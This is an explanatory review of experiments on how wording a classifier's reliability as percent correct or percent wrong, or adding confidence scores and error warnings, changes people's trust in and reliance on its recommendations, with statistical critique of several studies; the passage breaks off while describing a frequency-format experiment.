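# How the framing of a machine's reliability affects human trust in its recommendations

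## What trust, reliability and framing mean in these studies

Many people now see a machine's recommendation when they judge whether a loan applicant will repay, whether a mole needs a doctor's attention, or whether it will rain on a wedding day. The machine is often a classifier, a program that assigns each case to a category. Classifiers make mistakes, so their makers usually publish a figure for how reliable they are. Researchers who study framing test whether the wording of that figure changes how much people trust the machine and how often they follow its recommendations.

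Suppose a classifier sorts loan applications into "will repay" and "will default", and its makers test it on 1,000 old applications whose outcomes they know. It gets 800 right and 200 wrong. They can describe it as 80% correct (the correct frame) or 20% wrong (the error frame). Every prediction is either right or wrong, so each figure can be worked out from the other, and a loan officer who reasons only from the numbers has no reason to treat the two descriptions differently. If her own judgement is right 70% of the time, the classifier is more accurate than she is under either description. A bad loan also loses the same amount of money whichever description is used. She might wonder why someone chose to mention the errors, but she would then be making an inference about the speaker as well as reasoning from the numbers.

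### Trust and reliance

The usual definition of trust in this field comes from Lee and See's *Trust in automation* (2004), which describes it as the attitude that an agent, human or machine, will help a person reach a goal in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. *Measurement of Trust in Automation* (Kohn, de Visser and colleagues, 2021) points out that when either uncertainty or risk is absent, certainty and control take the place of trust. An online experiment in which participants lose nothing by answering wrongly is therefore a borderline case under this definition.

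Reliance is what people do with the recommendations, whether they follow them, override them, switch to them or hand over the whole task. Lee and See describe trust as an attitude shaped by beliefs about a system. Trust in turn shapes the intention to rely on the system, and that intention becomes behaviour if circumstances allow. Circumstances often prevent it, as when an operator trusts an automatic controller and intends to use it but has no time to switch it on.

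The loan officer's reliance on the classifier can change while her trust in it stays the same. In a quiet week, she initially disagrees with its recommendations on ten applications. She accepts four of them anyway, and on Friday she rates her trust at 5 out of 7. The next week her caseload doubles. She again disagrees with ten recommendations but accepts seven because she has no time to question them, and she still rates her trust at 5. Her reliance has risen from 40% to 70%. A batch of farm loans, which she knows little about, could have had the same effect. One established account holds that people rely on automation when their trust in it exceeds their confidence in themselves, so a fall in self-confidence can be enough to increase reliance.

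Experiments also find gaps between how much people say they trust a machine and how they act on its advice. In *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?*, Nizri, Azaria and colleagues (2025) showed 150 online workers rain forecasts for 20 days each and asked how likely they were to cancel an outdoor activity. The workers also rated their trust in the forecasting model. Different groups saw numerically different versions of the model's probabilities. One version brought people's decisions significantly closer to the forecasts than any other, but trust ratings did not differ significantly between versions, except that a control version with randomly chosen weather scored lowest. Each group had only 30 people, so the study could have missed a small difference in ratings. *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy* cites one study that found a strong relationship between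 ratings and behaviour, and others that found considerable gaps.

Trust calibration is the match between a person's trust and what the system can do. Lee and See call too much trust overtrust and too little distrust. Their example of overtrust is the crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty, who left a malfunctioning navigation system alone for 24 hours, until the ship ran aground. Their example of distrust is operators in some paper mills, who rejected automated controllers and lost much of the controllers' potential benefit. Lee and See also describe the resolution of trust, which is how much trust changes when capability changes. If a person's trust rating falls only from 5 to 4.8 while a classifier's accuracy falls from 90% to 60%, their trust has low resolution.

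Measuring calibration requires independent evidence of the system's performance. Rehman (2026), in *Cognitive transparency and trust calibration in explainable AI systems*, surveyed 342 AI users in South Korea and asked them to judge whether their own trust matched the system's performance. This measures perceived calibration, which Rehman warns may differ from actual calibration. Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, came closer to measuring actual calibration by comparing the ratings that 418 people in the UK gave a skin-lesion classifier with its performance on the 15 cases each person had seen. Even so, ratings and accuracy are on different scales, so nobody can say whether 5 out of 7 is too much trust for a classifier that is right 80% of the time. Asking people to estimate the accuracy avoids this problem, but it measures a belief, whereas trust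 is defined as an attitude.

### Where beliefs about reliability come from

People can learn about a classifier's reliability by being told an overall figure (stated reliability), by seeing a score beside each recommendation (a confidence score), or by watching how often the classifier is right (observed reliability). They also have prior expectations about whether machines err.

Rechkemmer and Yin (2022), in *When Confidence Meets Accuracy*, varied all three kinds of information in one experiment. Participants predicted whether someone at a speed-dating event would want to see their date again. They first read what percentage of the model's predictions had been correct on a large data set. Each prediction then came with a confidence score between 0 and 1, and participants saw how the model performed over 40 tasks. The scores affected people's belief that the model was right, but had no reliable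 effect on how often they followed it or how much they said they trusted it. Stated and observed accuracy affected all three. The claim that "reliability information changes trust" is therefore too vague to test unless it specifies which information and which response.

Observed reliability also varies by chance. A classifier with a long-run accuracy of 80% has about an 84% chance of getting between 14 and 18 of 20 predictions right, so one user may see 70% accuracy and another 90%. Rechkemmer and Yin found that people relied heavily on observed accuracy despite the small number of trials, which they call potentially irrational. Ventura and colleagues gave their participants five different introductions to the skin-lesion classifier and five different sets of cases, and the set of cases explained substantially more of the variation in responses than the introduction did. If an experiment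 on wording lets people see outcomes, it needs to show every group the same successes and failures, or chance differences may hide the effect of the wording.

### Confidence scores and what makes them calibrated

A classifier typically computes a probability and then converts it into a category. The probability it assigns to the chosen category is its confidence score. Scores are calibrated if they match how often the model is right. On days when a calibrated model puts the chance of rain at 80%, it rains about 80% of the time. Nizri and colleagues contrast this with an overconfident model whose 90% forecasts of rain come true only 70% of the time.

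Suppose a classifier makes ten predictions and each carries a score of 80%. If the scores are calibrated, about eight should be right. Six right would suggest overconfidence, though weakly, since a calibrated classifier would do that badly or worse in about 12% of such batches. Researchers therefore pool thousands of predictions, group them into bins of similar score, and average the gap between score and success. The result is the expected calibration error:

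$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

Here *n* is the number of predictions, |*B*ₘ| is the number in bin *m*, acc is the share of predictions in that bin that were right, and conf is their average score. The ten predictions with six right all fall in one bin, so the error is |0.6 − 0.8| = 0.2.

Calibration is a different property from accuracy. The rain model that Nizri and colleagues trained was right 79.5% of the time, with a calibration error of 0.089. A standard correction to its scores reduced the error to 0.008 but barely changed the accuracy, which rose to 79.7%, so "about 80% correct" describes both versions. Calibrated scores can also be useless for telling cases apart. A classifier that is right 80% of the time and attaches a score of 80% to every prediction is calibrated, but users learn nothing from the scores beyond its overall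 accuracy.

Trust calibration, which concerns a person's attitude, is easily confused with classifier calibration, which concerns the numbers a program produces. People can distrust calibrated scores, and they can place about the right amount of trust in a program whose scores are poorly calibrated.

### Framing, and what counts as a test of it

A framing effect occurs when people judge the same facts differently depending on how they are presented. FORRT's *Framing Effect* gives the example of milk described as 96.5% fat free or as containing 3.5% fat. *All Frames Are Not Created Equal* (Levin, Schneider and Gaeth, 1998) divides framing effects into types, partly to clear up apparent confusions in the literature.

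In attribute framing, researchers describe one property of a thing in positive or negative terms and ask people to judge the thing. Examples are the milk and the classifier described as either 80% correct or 20% wrong.

In studies of risky-choice framing, people choose between options that differ in risk, with the outcomes described as gains or as losses. For example, a clinic might have 100 scans to read. A slow manual procedure will certainly get 80 right, while a machine has an 80% chance of getting all 100 right and a 20% chance of getting none right. Described by their failures, the manual procedure will certainly misread 20 scans, and the machine has a 20% chance of misreading all 100. The expected number of correct readings is 80 for both options under either description, so the studies test whether the wording changes people's choice between the certain option and the gamble. Prospect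 theory, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's account of how people weigh gains, losses and probabilities, deals with choices of this kind.

Someone who only rates a classifier described as "20% wrong" is not deciding whether to take a gamble, so applying prospect theory to that rating needs justification. The distinction is less clear when participants must bet money on either the classifier's answer or their own, because the wording describes an attribute but the response is a risky choice.

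A pure framing study changes the wording and keeps the information the same, so a reader of one version could work out the other without any further facts. For example, a reader told that a system is "80% correct" can work out that it is "20% wrong". Comparing a display that has a confidence score with one that doesn't is not pure framing, because a reader can't work out the score from the display without it. In *Misplaced Trust*, Suresh, Lao and Liccardi (2020) had 175 adults compare crowd sizes and identify similar-looking animals with a classifier's help, and found that four different types of information about the system all increased trust in its recommendations. This finding is about adding information, so it isn't evidence on whether "correct" or "wrong" is the better word.

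Some failures of the check are easier to miss. An interval of 70–90% gives a range, which a single figure of 80% does not. A display that reads "80% husky, 15% wolf, 5% fox" also gives more information than "80% husky", which doesn't show how the remaining 20% is divided. If the error frame appears in red beside a warning triangle and the correct frame appears in plain black, the experiment has changed both the wording and the visual design, so the result cannot be attributed to the wording alone. Adding a group that sees no figure is harmless, provided the framing claim rests on the comparison between the correct frame and the error frame.

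### How researchers measure trust

Kohn and colleagues catalogued 30 measures of trust in automation. The most common was a rating scale that researchers had made up for their own study, often a single question about how much the participant trusts the system. Rating scales are easy to use and let researchers ask about the attitude directly. But answering them either interrupts the task or, if left until the end, depends on memory. Results are also hard to compare across studies when researchers write their own questions.

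It also matters what participants are asked to trust. *Understanding the Effects of Miscalibrated AI Confidence on User Trust* (2024) used separate seven-point scales for trust in an AI's predictions, in its confidence scores and in its overall capability. The separation makes sense because when a classifier attaches 55% confidence to a doubtful prediction, the score may deserve trust and the prediction very little. But participants may not make such fine distinctions. Those in the study by Ventura and colleagues struggled to tell trust, trustworthiness and accuracy apart.

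Agreement, the share of final decisions that match the recommendations, avoids asking people anything. Its weakness is that people often agree with a machine by coincidence. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, therefore define reliance only over disagreements:

$$\gamma = \Pr[\,a = y^{AI} \mid y^{AI} \neq y^{H}\,]$$

Reliance is the probability that the final decision *a* matches the AI's recommendation, given that this recommendation differs from the person's own decision. If the loan officer's own decisions match the classifier's recommendations on seven out of ten applications, and she switches to its recommendation on one of the other three, her agreement is 80% and her reliance is one in three.

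Studies apply this idea by measuring switching. Participants commit to an answer, see the recommendation, and may then revise. Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach (2019), in *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models*, counted how often people changed their predictions to match the model's, and also collected trust ratings. Committing to an answer first can itself reduce over-reliance, so the procedure may change the behavior it is meant to measure. Participants can also switch to the model's answer only when they first disagreed with it, so the other tasks provide no data on switching. If a person and a classifier are each right 80% of the time on a two-way choice and err independently, they will disagree on only about six tasks in 20.

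Delegation means handing the machine a task the person could have done themselves. Kohn and colleagues regard it as a strong sign of trust, but the experimenter has to build the task around it, and a tired or unsure person may delegate without much trust. Some studies do not measure behaviour. *Missing Pieces* (2024), a study of gig drivers using an AI decision aid, recorded whether drivers raised or kept their intended level of reliance, which comes one step before behaviour in Lee and See's chain.

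*Psychophysiological markers of trust in automation* points out that behaviour alone would not distinguish a person who follows a machine because she thinks highly of it from one who follows it despite thinking little of it. This is a further problem for all the behavioural measures, and Kohn and colleagues therefore recommend pairing them with ratings. A framing study that reports only behaviour or only ratings leaves open whether the wording changed what people thought of the machine, what they did with it, or both.

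## Stating a system's accuracy as percent correct or percent wrong

Earlier work on attribute framing suggests that people will trust a classifier more when told it is 80% correct than when told it is 20% wrong. In 1988 Levin, Schnittjer and Thee described a medical treatment as having either a 50% success rate or a 50% failure rate. People who read about the success rate rated the treatment as more effective and were more willing to recommend it. Vicente and Matute (2026) cite this result in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, where they test the same idea on an AI's recommendations. At least three other teams have compared percent correct with percent wrong for an automated system, and the results conflict.

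### The first comparisons

In 2005, Lacson, Wiegmann and Madhavan had participants look for a signal letter among other letters with the help of an automated aid, which the researchers described as either 80% correct or 20% incorrect. Vicente and Matute report that the wording influenced how people used the aid, but don't give the direction or size of the effect.

Kim and Song used the Desert Survival Problem, in which people imagine being stranded in a desert and choose the items that would best help them survive. An AI gave them recommendations. One group read nothing about the AI's performance, another read that it had a 20% error rate, and a third read that it had 80% accuracy. People who read either figure reported less trust in the AI and were less likely to accept its recommendations than people who read no figure. Kim and Song found no difference between the two frames.

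Their experiment had 120 participants, so if the groups were equal, about 40 people read each version. Comparing groups of that size can reliably detect only differences of about 0.6 standard deviations or more (the standard deviation measures how widely people's answers spread). Many framing effects are smaller than that. The result makes a large difference between the frames unlikely on this task, but the experiment could have missed a modest one.

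### Frames without numbers in a driving simulator

Li, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Effect of Reliability, Its Framing and Error Bias on Trust*, tested 30 people, nearly all of them students, in a driving simulator in Munich. Each person took 16 drives in a self-driving car along a foggy road. As the car neared a crossroads, the system reported whether it had detected a moving obstacle and suggested either braking or driving on. The participant then had seven seconds to choose. Participants were split into three groups of ten, and the system was right on 100% of drives for one group, 75% for another and 50% for the third.

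Before each drive, a sentence about the system's reliability appeared on a screen for five seconds. For every participant, the sentence gave the percent correct before half of the drives and the percent wrong before the other half. The researchers told participants that each drive used a new system from a different supplier, so that their opinion of one system would not carry over to the next.

The sentences described accuracy in words instead of percentages. For the 75% system, the correct frame was "a relatively high chance of driving task success" and the error frame was "a relatively low chance of driving task failure". A participant might take the first to mean that the system succeeds 70% of the time and the second to mean that it fails 10% of the time, which implies 90% success. The two sentences would then convey different information, so the experiment is not a pure test of framing.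 One participant said he wanted to know what degree the adverbs stood for.

On a five-point scale, trust averaged 3.56 after the error frame and 3.47 after the correct frame. This is the opposite of the usual prediction, but the difference was not significant (p = .092, meaning that a gap at least this large would turn up about 9% of the time if the frame had no effect). The frame explained about 0.6% of the variation in ratings that the other factors left over (partial eta squared = .006). The system's actual reliability had a far larger effect, with trust averaging 3.09 in the 50% group and 4.05 in the 100% group.

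The frame also had no significant effect on how often people did what the system suggested, but this measure had little chance of detecting one because it measured agreement with the system rather than reliance on it. Participants followed 100% of the perfect system's suggestions, 76% of the 75% accurate system's and 52% of the 50% accurate system's. Those are almost exactly the rates to expect if everyone looked at the road, did the right thing, and agreed with the system only when it was right. Participants did the right thing on 98% of drives, so most of them were probably deciding from what they saw on the road.

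Repetition may also have weakened the effect of the framing. Several participants told Li and colleagues that they had noticed no difference between the two wordings, and one said that he was somewhat numb to them by the last few drives. Someone who sees both wordings also has more chance to realise that they mean the same thing.

### An experiment with a fictitious disease

Experiment 1 of Vicente and Matute is a cleaner test because separate groups read the same figure in nearly identical sentences. In it, 175 Spanish-speaking university students played clinicians looking for a fictitious disease in tissue samples. Each sample contained dark and light cells. A majority of dark cells meant disease for some participants, and a majority of light cells did for others.

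After some practice, the students classified 60 samples with an AI's help. The AI's label, positive or negative, appeared with each sample, so no student answered before seeing it. Beforehand, 64 students read that "20% of the recommendations made by the AI are wrong", 52 read that 80% were correct, and 59 read no figure. The AI was wrong on 10 of the 60 samples, or 16.7%, which the researchers rounded to 20%.

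The AI made all ten mistakes on samples with 40% dark cells and 60% light cells. The researchers put none of these mistakes among the first ten samples, so that a bad first impression would not mask the effect of the wording. They then had the students classify 25 more samples without the AI, to see whether the students would keep making its mistake.

On the ten misleading samples, students in the error frame made errors 13% of the time, students in the correct frame 20%, and students given no accuracy figure 29%. After the AI was turned off, the error rates on samples of the same kind were 7%, 13% and 19%. On the other samples, the groups did about equally well.

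Some of these errors may have had nothing to do with the AI. In Experiment 3, people who worked without AI misjudged 13% of samples with the same mix of cells, the same rate as students in the error frame in Experiment 1. Those students may therefore hardly have followed the wrong advice at all. However, the match may be a coincidence, because the people in Experiment 3 were older and came from an online panel, and earlier studies with this task found unaided error rates of 6% or less.

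### Whether stressing error works better than stressing accuracy

Vicente and Matute conclude that emphasising the risk of error reduced the tendency to follow incorrect suggestions more than emphasising accuracy did, but their direct comparison of the two frames does not support this.

The misleading samples were divided into three blocks of five, two with the AI on and one with it off. The groups differed significantly only in the second block, where the only significant difference was between the error frame and no figure (p = .022). The correct frame did not differ significantly from no figure (p = .262) or from the error frame (p = .997).

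The researchers seem to base their conclusion on the fact that one frame differed significantly from no figure and the other didn't, but this doesn't show that the frames differ from each other. If a reduction in errors had to reach 10 percentage points to be significant, an 11-point reduction would qualify and a 9-point reduction wouldn't, though they differ by only 2 points. In this study, the group sizes and test statistics for the second block (t = 3.41 for the error frame against no figure and t = 2.45 for the correct frame against no figure) imply that the correct frame achieved about three-quarters of the error frame's reduction.

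The p-value of .997 also does not prove that the frames are equivalent. The researchers corrected for making many comparisons, which pushes the p-value of a small difference towards 1. Without the correction, the same test statistic (t = −0.80) would give a p-value of about .42.

Over all ten misleading samples, the error frame's rate was 7 points lower than the correct frame's. The published averages and standard deviations give a 95% confidence interval for the difference from about 5 points in favour of the correct frame to about 19 points in favour of the error frame, so the error frame might be much better, no better or slightly worse. If the true difference is 7 points, an experiment would need roughly 300 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting it. This experiment had groups of 64 and 52, which gave it a chance of a little under one in four.

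Even the overall difference between the three groups depends on how the data are analyzed. Students made more errors when the AI's wrong label was a false positive (disease in a healthy patient) than when it was a false negative. When the researchers accounted for the type of wrong label in their analysis of the samples classified with the AI on, the difference between the groups was no longer statistically significant (p = .068). They maintain that their main result still holds.

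The evidence that the wording protected students from picking up the AI's mistake is weaker still. After the AI was turned off, the groups did not differ significantly on the misleading kind of sample. The researchers also included five ambiguous samples, half dark and half light, to test whether students would classify them in the direction of the AI's mistake. Students did so 45% of the time in the error frame, 46% in the correct frame and 54% with no figure, but these differences were also not significant (p = .395).

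Following the AI less can also hurt people's performance if they reject good advice, as the paper-mill operators did. This was hardly a risk for these students, who could classify nearly every sample correctly without help, but on harder tasks rejecting good advice can lead to more mistakes. *Leaving money on the table* (2025) reports that people who use diagnostic aids typically perform below the best possible level, in a way that suggests they use the aids too little. If the error frame does make people more cautious, it could worsen this problem.

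### What the students thought the error rate was

At the end of Experiment 1, the students estimated what percentage of the AI's recommendations had been wrong. The average estimate was 27.3% in the error frame, 35% in the correct frame and 22.3% in the group given no figure. The true percentage was 16.7%, so all three groups overestimated it.

The students in the correct frame gave the highest estimate of how often the AI was wrong, even though they had read that it was right 80% of the time. If the error frame works by making an AI seem less accurate, the students who read that frame should have given the highest estimate. The students with no figure gave the estimate closest to the true rate but made the most errors on the misleading samples. Knowing roughly how often the AI was wrong did not help them enough in recognising its mistakes.

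The estimate in the correct frame may be high because some students mistakenly gave the percentage of recommendations that were right. If 8 of the 52 had answered "80%" and the rest had answered like the students in the error frame, the average would have been about 35% and the standard deviation about 23 points, close to the published values of 35% and 23.5 points. This is only a guess, but it would be easy to check because Vicente and Matute have made their data public.

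The experiment does not show whether the frames changed trust. On a nine-point scale, the students rated their trust in healthcare AI in general rather than in the system they had just used. The researchers report that students with higher ratings tended to make more errors on the misleading samples (a correlation of .37), but they do not report how the ratings differed between the frames.

### General warnings about error

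In their other two experiments, Vicente and Matute replaced the figure with a general warning. The warning adds information, so these experiments don't test framing, but they are relevant to whether drawing attention to error makes people more careful.

In Experiment 2, all 198 online participants read that recommendations from diagnostic AI can help reduce human error. Half also read that such systems are fallible, can be biased and can make wrong recommendations. The other half read only the favourable statement, which may have enlarged the difference between the groups. The AI was again wrong on one kind of sample, this time those with 60% dark cells.

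Warned participants made errors on about 17% of the misleading samples, compared with about 30% for unwarned participants. The gap remained after the researchers switched the AI off, and the overall effect of the warning was significant (p = .005). Warned participants were also more likely to say they had noticed errors by the AI (93% against 82%), but their estimates of how often it was wrong were not significantly higher.

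Experiment 3 repeated this with 243 people and added a group that read the warning but worked with the AI off. This time the warning made little difference when the AI was on. Warned participants made errors on 32% of the misleading samples and unwarned participants on 35%. People without the AI made errors on only 4% of the same samples, so the AI's bad advice caused most of the errors in both of the other groups.

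The table gives all three experiments' error rates on the kind of sample the AI got wrong. The rates for Experiment 2 are averages over participants who saw false positives and those who saw false negatives.

| Experiment | What participants read | Errors in the first phase | Errors in the second phase (AI off) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% wrong | 13% | 7% |
| 1 | 80% correct | 20% | 13% |
| 1 | No figure | 29% | 19% |
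| 2 | General warning | 17% | 14% |
| 2 | No warning | 30% | 28% |
| 3 | General warning | 32% | 15% |
| 3 | No warning | 35% | 24% |
| 3 | General warning, AI off throughout | 4% | 6% |

The researchers argue that the warning in Experiment 3 still protected people once the AI was off, because unwarned participants then made significantly more errors than people who had never had the AI, while warned participants did not. This argument has the same weakness as the one in Experiment 1. The difference between warned and unwarned participants was not significant, and the warned group's error rate of 15% was halfway between the other two groups' rates of 6% and 24%.

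In Experiment 3, participants rated their trust in AI in healthcare on a nine-point scale. Warned participants averaged 6.24 and unwarned participants 6.31, so the warning hardly changed this general kind of trust. Participants who had worked without the AI averaged 5.79.

A stronger warning may do more to reduce over-reliance. *Framing the fallibility of Computer-Aided Detection aids cancer detection* describes three experiments in which people searched mammograms with the help of software that marks possible cancers. In the first, a statement about the software's benefits or costs made no difference to over-reliance. In the second, a more forceful warning and instructions about the costs reduced it. The third gave a similar result with rarer cancers. Vicente and Matute also suggest, based on the third experiment in their own study, that a simple message may not be enough.

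### The effect of giving any figure at all

An experiment can separate the effect of giving an accuracy figure from the effect of its wording only if one group sees no figure. Kim and Song included such a group and found an effect of giving the figure but not of how it was framed. Vicente and Matute's results could fit the same pattern, since error rates were lower with either frame than with no figure, although the difference was significant only for the error frame.

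In those two experiments the figure made people more wary. *The Effect of Informing Participants of the Response Bias* (Knocton, Hunter and colleagues, 2021) found that a figure about errors could also increase trust. Seventy people recruited from a Canadian university community looked for naval mines in sonar images, using a system that drew a box around anything it classified as a mine. The system was wrong on 17 images in each set of 100, but the researchers set it to make either 6 false alarms and 11 misses or 12 false alarms and 5 misses.

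Half of the participants learned the false-alarm rate before each set. The rates were 12% and 24% of the 50 images without a mine, the only images on which a false alarm can occur. Informed participants trusted the system more than uninformed ones (p = .040, partial eta squared = .06). When the system raised more false alarms, uninformed participants became more willing to report a mine themselves, although mines were no more common. Informed participants' judgements changed much less.

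Besides the figure, the informed participants also read that a commander had chosen the setting and that it affected how many mines the system would find. This explanation for the false alarms may have raised their trust as much as the figure did, and the experiment can't separate the two effects.

A figure might lower trust in one study and raise it in another because people without a figure assume different things. If people in the Desert Survival Problem assumed that the AI was nearly always right, a figure of 80% would have disappointed them. Everyone in the mine study had read that the system was imperfect and had seen examples of its mistakes, so a figure of 12% or 24% could have reassured people who didn't know how many errors to expect.

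The effect of an accuracy figure should also depend on how good people are at the task themselves. In three experiments in *Adapting to the algorithm*, Liang, Sloane and colleagues told people how accurate an algorithm was and gave them training and feedback to help them judge their own skill. People ignored the algorithm when the task was easier and relied on it when the task was harder. The students in the tissue experiment could classify almost every sample correctly alone, so both frames gave them good reason to ignore an AI that was right 80% of the time. This may be why they made fewer errors when told the percent correct than when given no figure, even though that frame sounds favourable.

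### Why the studies disagree

Much of the disagreement could be chance. With groups the size of those used by Kim and Song or by Vicente and Matute, an experiment will usually miss a small framing effect and will sometimes overestimate it. If the true effect were small, we would expect some studies to find an effect and others to find none, but such mixed results could also occur if there were no effect.

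Differences in stakes are a less convincing explanation. Vicente and Matute point out that a medical diagnosis matters more than finding letters or choosing desert equipment, but the disease was fictitious, so no patient suffered when a student was wrong. Li and colleagues found no framing effect even though they simulated collisions with pedestrians. The severity of an error may matter more once people have seen it happen. Manne (2025), in *UB study finds framing can boost employee confidence in AI*, reports research in which describing an AI as competent made people more forgiving of small mistakes but could not restore trust after a major one. However, that research tested praise for an AI, not the same accuracy figure stated as percent correct or percent wrong.

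The tasks also differed in how easily people could see that the machine was wrong. Few people know whether a mirror is more useful than a map in a desert, so Kim and Song's participants had little besides the stated figure by which to judge the machine. In the tissue experiment, a student who looked carefully could see that a label was wrong. A frame might matter most when people have no other evidence about the machine, or it might matter only when they can act on it by checking more carefully. Kim and Song's null result is only weak evidence against the first possibility because their groups were small.

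The timing of errors in the tissue experiment somewhat supports the second. All three groups made similar numbers of errors on the first five misleading samples. On the next five, students with no figure made significantly more errors than before, while the other two groups' error rates stayed fairly constant. Students with no figure seem to have relied on the AI more as the task went on, and seeing either figure may have kept the others checking its recommendations.

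The studies also measured different responses. Li and colleagues collected trust ratings after every drive, along with a measure of agreement that could hardly detect reliance. The tissue experiment mainly measured errors on misleading samples. Since reliance can change while trust stays the same, a wording could affect those errors without affecting trust ratings. Kim and Song measured both trust and acceptance and found no difference between the frames on either, so the choice of measure cannot explain all of the disagreement between the studies.

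The last possible explanation is the type of error. Li and colleagues report that trust was higher on drives where the system's possible mistake was a false alarm (3.57) than on drives where it was a miss (3.46). Participants said in interviews that hitting a pedestrian seemed much too severe a consequence. The statistical evidence for the difference is doubtful. The researchers call it significant, but they print the same F value as for the frame, 2.844, which corresponds to p = .092 with their data. The F value is probably a misprint. In the tissue task, students in Experiment 1 made more errors when the wrong label was a false positive, but the type of error had no significant effect in Experiments 2 and 3.

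A user may need to know how many of a system's errors are false alarms and how many are misses, but can't tell from either "80% correct" or "20% wrong". The mine-detection system was right on 83% of images at both settings. At the setting with few false alarms, 87% of the images where it drew a box contained a mine, and 80% of the images where it drew none had no mine. At the other setting, these figures were 79% and 88%. An operator should therefore trust the boxes more at the first setting and their absence more at the second, but she could not learn this from the overall figure, whether it was stated as percent correct or percent wrong.

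## Showing confidence or uncertainty with each recommendation

A confidence score beside each recommendation lets the loan officer follow some and reject others. Without scores, if the classifier is right on 80% of applications, she is right on 70%, and she has no idea which ones it gets wrong, she does best by following it every time. Suppose instead that she sees calibrated scores, which are 95% for half of the applications and 65% for the other half. The classifier is still right 80% of the time overall, but she can follow it on the high-scoring half and use her own judgement on the rest. If her own judgement is right 70% of the time on both halves, her decisions will be right on 82.5% of all the applications.

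She gains those 2.5 points only if she is more accurate than the classifier where its scores are low. Applications that are hard for the classifier may well be hard for her too. If she is right on only 60% of the low-scoring half, she should follow the classifier there as well, and the scores don't help her.

Confidence scores could also just make a user warier of the classifier. Suppose it makes 100 recommendations, 80 right and 20 wrong, and without scores she accepts 90% of the right ones and 60% of the wrong ones. If scores change those rates to 90% and 30%, she has become better at telling right recommendations from wrong ones. If they change the rates to 70% and 40%, she avoids four bad recommendations but rejects sixteen more good ones. The gap between the rates is still 30 points, so she is no better at telling them apart. Overall acceptance falls in both cases, so an experimenter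 can only distinguish the two by counting acceptances of right and wrong recommendations separately, and many don't.

### One score in several formats

Designers can show the same confidence score in many ways. For a classifier that predicts "will repay" with a score of 90%, the table compares each format with the plain statement that the prediction is 90% likely to be right.

| Format | Example | Information compared with "90% likely to be right" |
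|---|---|---|
| Chance wrong | 10% likely to be wrong | The same |
| Simple frequency | Right in 9 out of 10 cases like this | The same |
| Counted frequency | Right in 180 of 200 similar cases | More: the number of cases behind the figure |
| Interval | Between 85% and 93% likely to be right | Different: a range in place of a single figure |
| Colour or icon | A green label | Less, unless a key gives the exact figure |
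| Words | "I'm fairly sure" | Less, and readers may disagree about what it means |

Stating a classifier's 90% success rate as a counted frequency lets a careful reader judge how precise that figure is. If the classifier was right in 180 of 200 similar cases, a standard 95% interval for its true success rate runs from about 85% to 93%. If it was right in 18 of 20, the interval runs from about 70% to 97%. A cautious person could reasonably trust the 90% more when it comes from 200 cases.

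Some displays show the chance of an outcome instead of the chance that the recommendation is right. For example, if a classifier estimates that a loan applicant has a 10% chance of repaying, it predicts "will default" with a confidence score of 90%. A loan officer who sees only "10% chance of repayment" has to subtract the figure from 100% to work out that the prediction is fairly likely to be right.

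### Chance of success against chance of failure

A 2025 master's thesis in psychology from the University of Alabama in Huntsville is the closest test of a confidence display against an uncertainty display. Participants worked with an automated teammate whose suggestions came with a certainty icon showing 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100%. Each participant saw 30 icons that gave the chance of success and 30 that gave the chance of failure. The icons were red for some participants, green for others and black for the rest.

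The five levels are symmetrical, so every failure icon has an exact success counterpart (25% failure is 75% success). Colour varied separately from wording, so their effects can be told apart.

Wording, colour and the percentage each significantly affected how participants responded to the suggestions. Participants used the percentages when deciding whether to accept a suggestion, and red icons slowed their responses. The thesis describes the effect of the wording as risk aversion, in which participants rejected negative outcomes with less sensitivity than positive ones. This seems to mean that acceptance followed the percentage less closely when it was given as a chance of failure.

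If so, the uncertainty display didn't make people more discerning, even though it was meant to draw attention to possible errors. A person whose acceptance barely changes between a 25% and a 75% chance of failure is making poor use of the score.

Reduced sensitivity to failure percentages could also arise without risk aversion. Everyone saw both kinds of icon, so some people may occasionally have read a failure percentage as a success percentage. Suppose people accept 90% of suggestions marked 75% success and 20% of those marked 25% success, a difference of 70 points. If they misread one failure icon in ten, they will accept 83% of suggestions marked 25% failure and 27% of those marked 75% failure, a difference of 56 points. Giving each person only one wording would make this mistake less likely.

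Sánchez Olszewski (2024), in *Designing Human-AI Systems*, did use separate groups, with a much larger sample of 750 online participants. They played recruiters and decided which graduates to invite for an interview. Each candidate's page listed grades, work experience and a test score, followed by a figure from a statistical model. One group saw the figure as a probability of success, another as a probability of failure, and a third saw both in a small table. After five training candidates, all participants judged the same ten candidates.

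The wording had no significant effect on how often participants agreed with the AI (p = .307). Fewer than half passed both attention checks, but the effect was also not significant among the 360 who did (p = .604).

These figures describe the candidate, not the reliability of the recommendation, so the study doesn't quite test confidence against uncertainty. Its measure of agreement could also have hidden an effect. Sánchez Olszewski counted it as agreement when a participant invited someone with at least a 50% chance of success or turned down someone with less. Suppose six of the ten candidates had at least a 50% chance and four had less, and the success wording made people 10 points more likely to invite any candidate. Agreement would rise by 10 points on the six and fall by 10 points on the four, for a net rise of only 2 points. Comparing invitation rates would have been more informative.

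His own explanation is that the other facts about the candidates weakened the effect of the frame. In the classic studies of attribute framing, participants had little other information. Those who rated basketball players, for instance, saw only the percentage of shots made or missed. His explanation is plausible, and it would mean that wording matters less for professionals who have a full file than for people who see only a label and a number.

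### Percentages and frequencies

People often find frequencies easier to understand than probabilities, and guidance on explaining medical risks to patients recommends giving both. In *Communicating Uncertainty in Explanations of the Outcomes of Machine Learning Models*, Zukerman and Maruf (2024) tested whether this helps with predictions from a classifier. They asked 86 participants to imagine that a retirement village had bought an AI to predict which residents were at risk of coronary heart disease. For each of four residents, participants made their own guess, saw the AI's prediction with a short explanation, and rated how likely they were to accept the prediction on a seven-point scale. Then they saw how confident the AI was and gave a second rating.

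One group saw a percentage ("90% confident"). Another saw the percentage and a count, such as 180 correct predictions out of 200 similar residents. The researchers set the confidence at either 90% or 65%, and the count was out of either 200 or 20.

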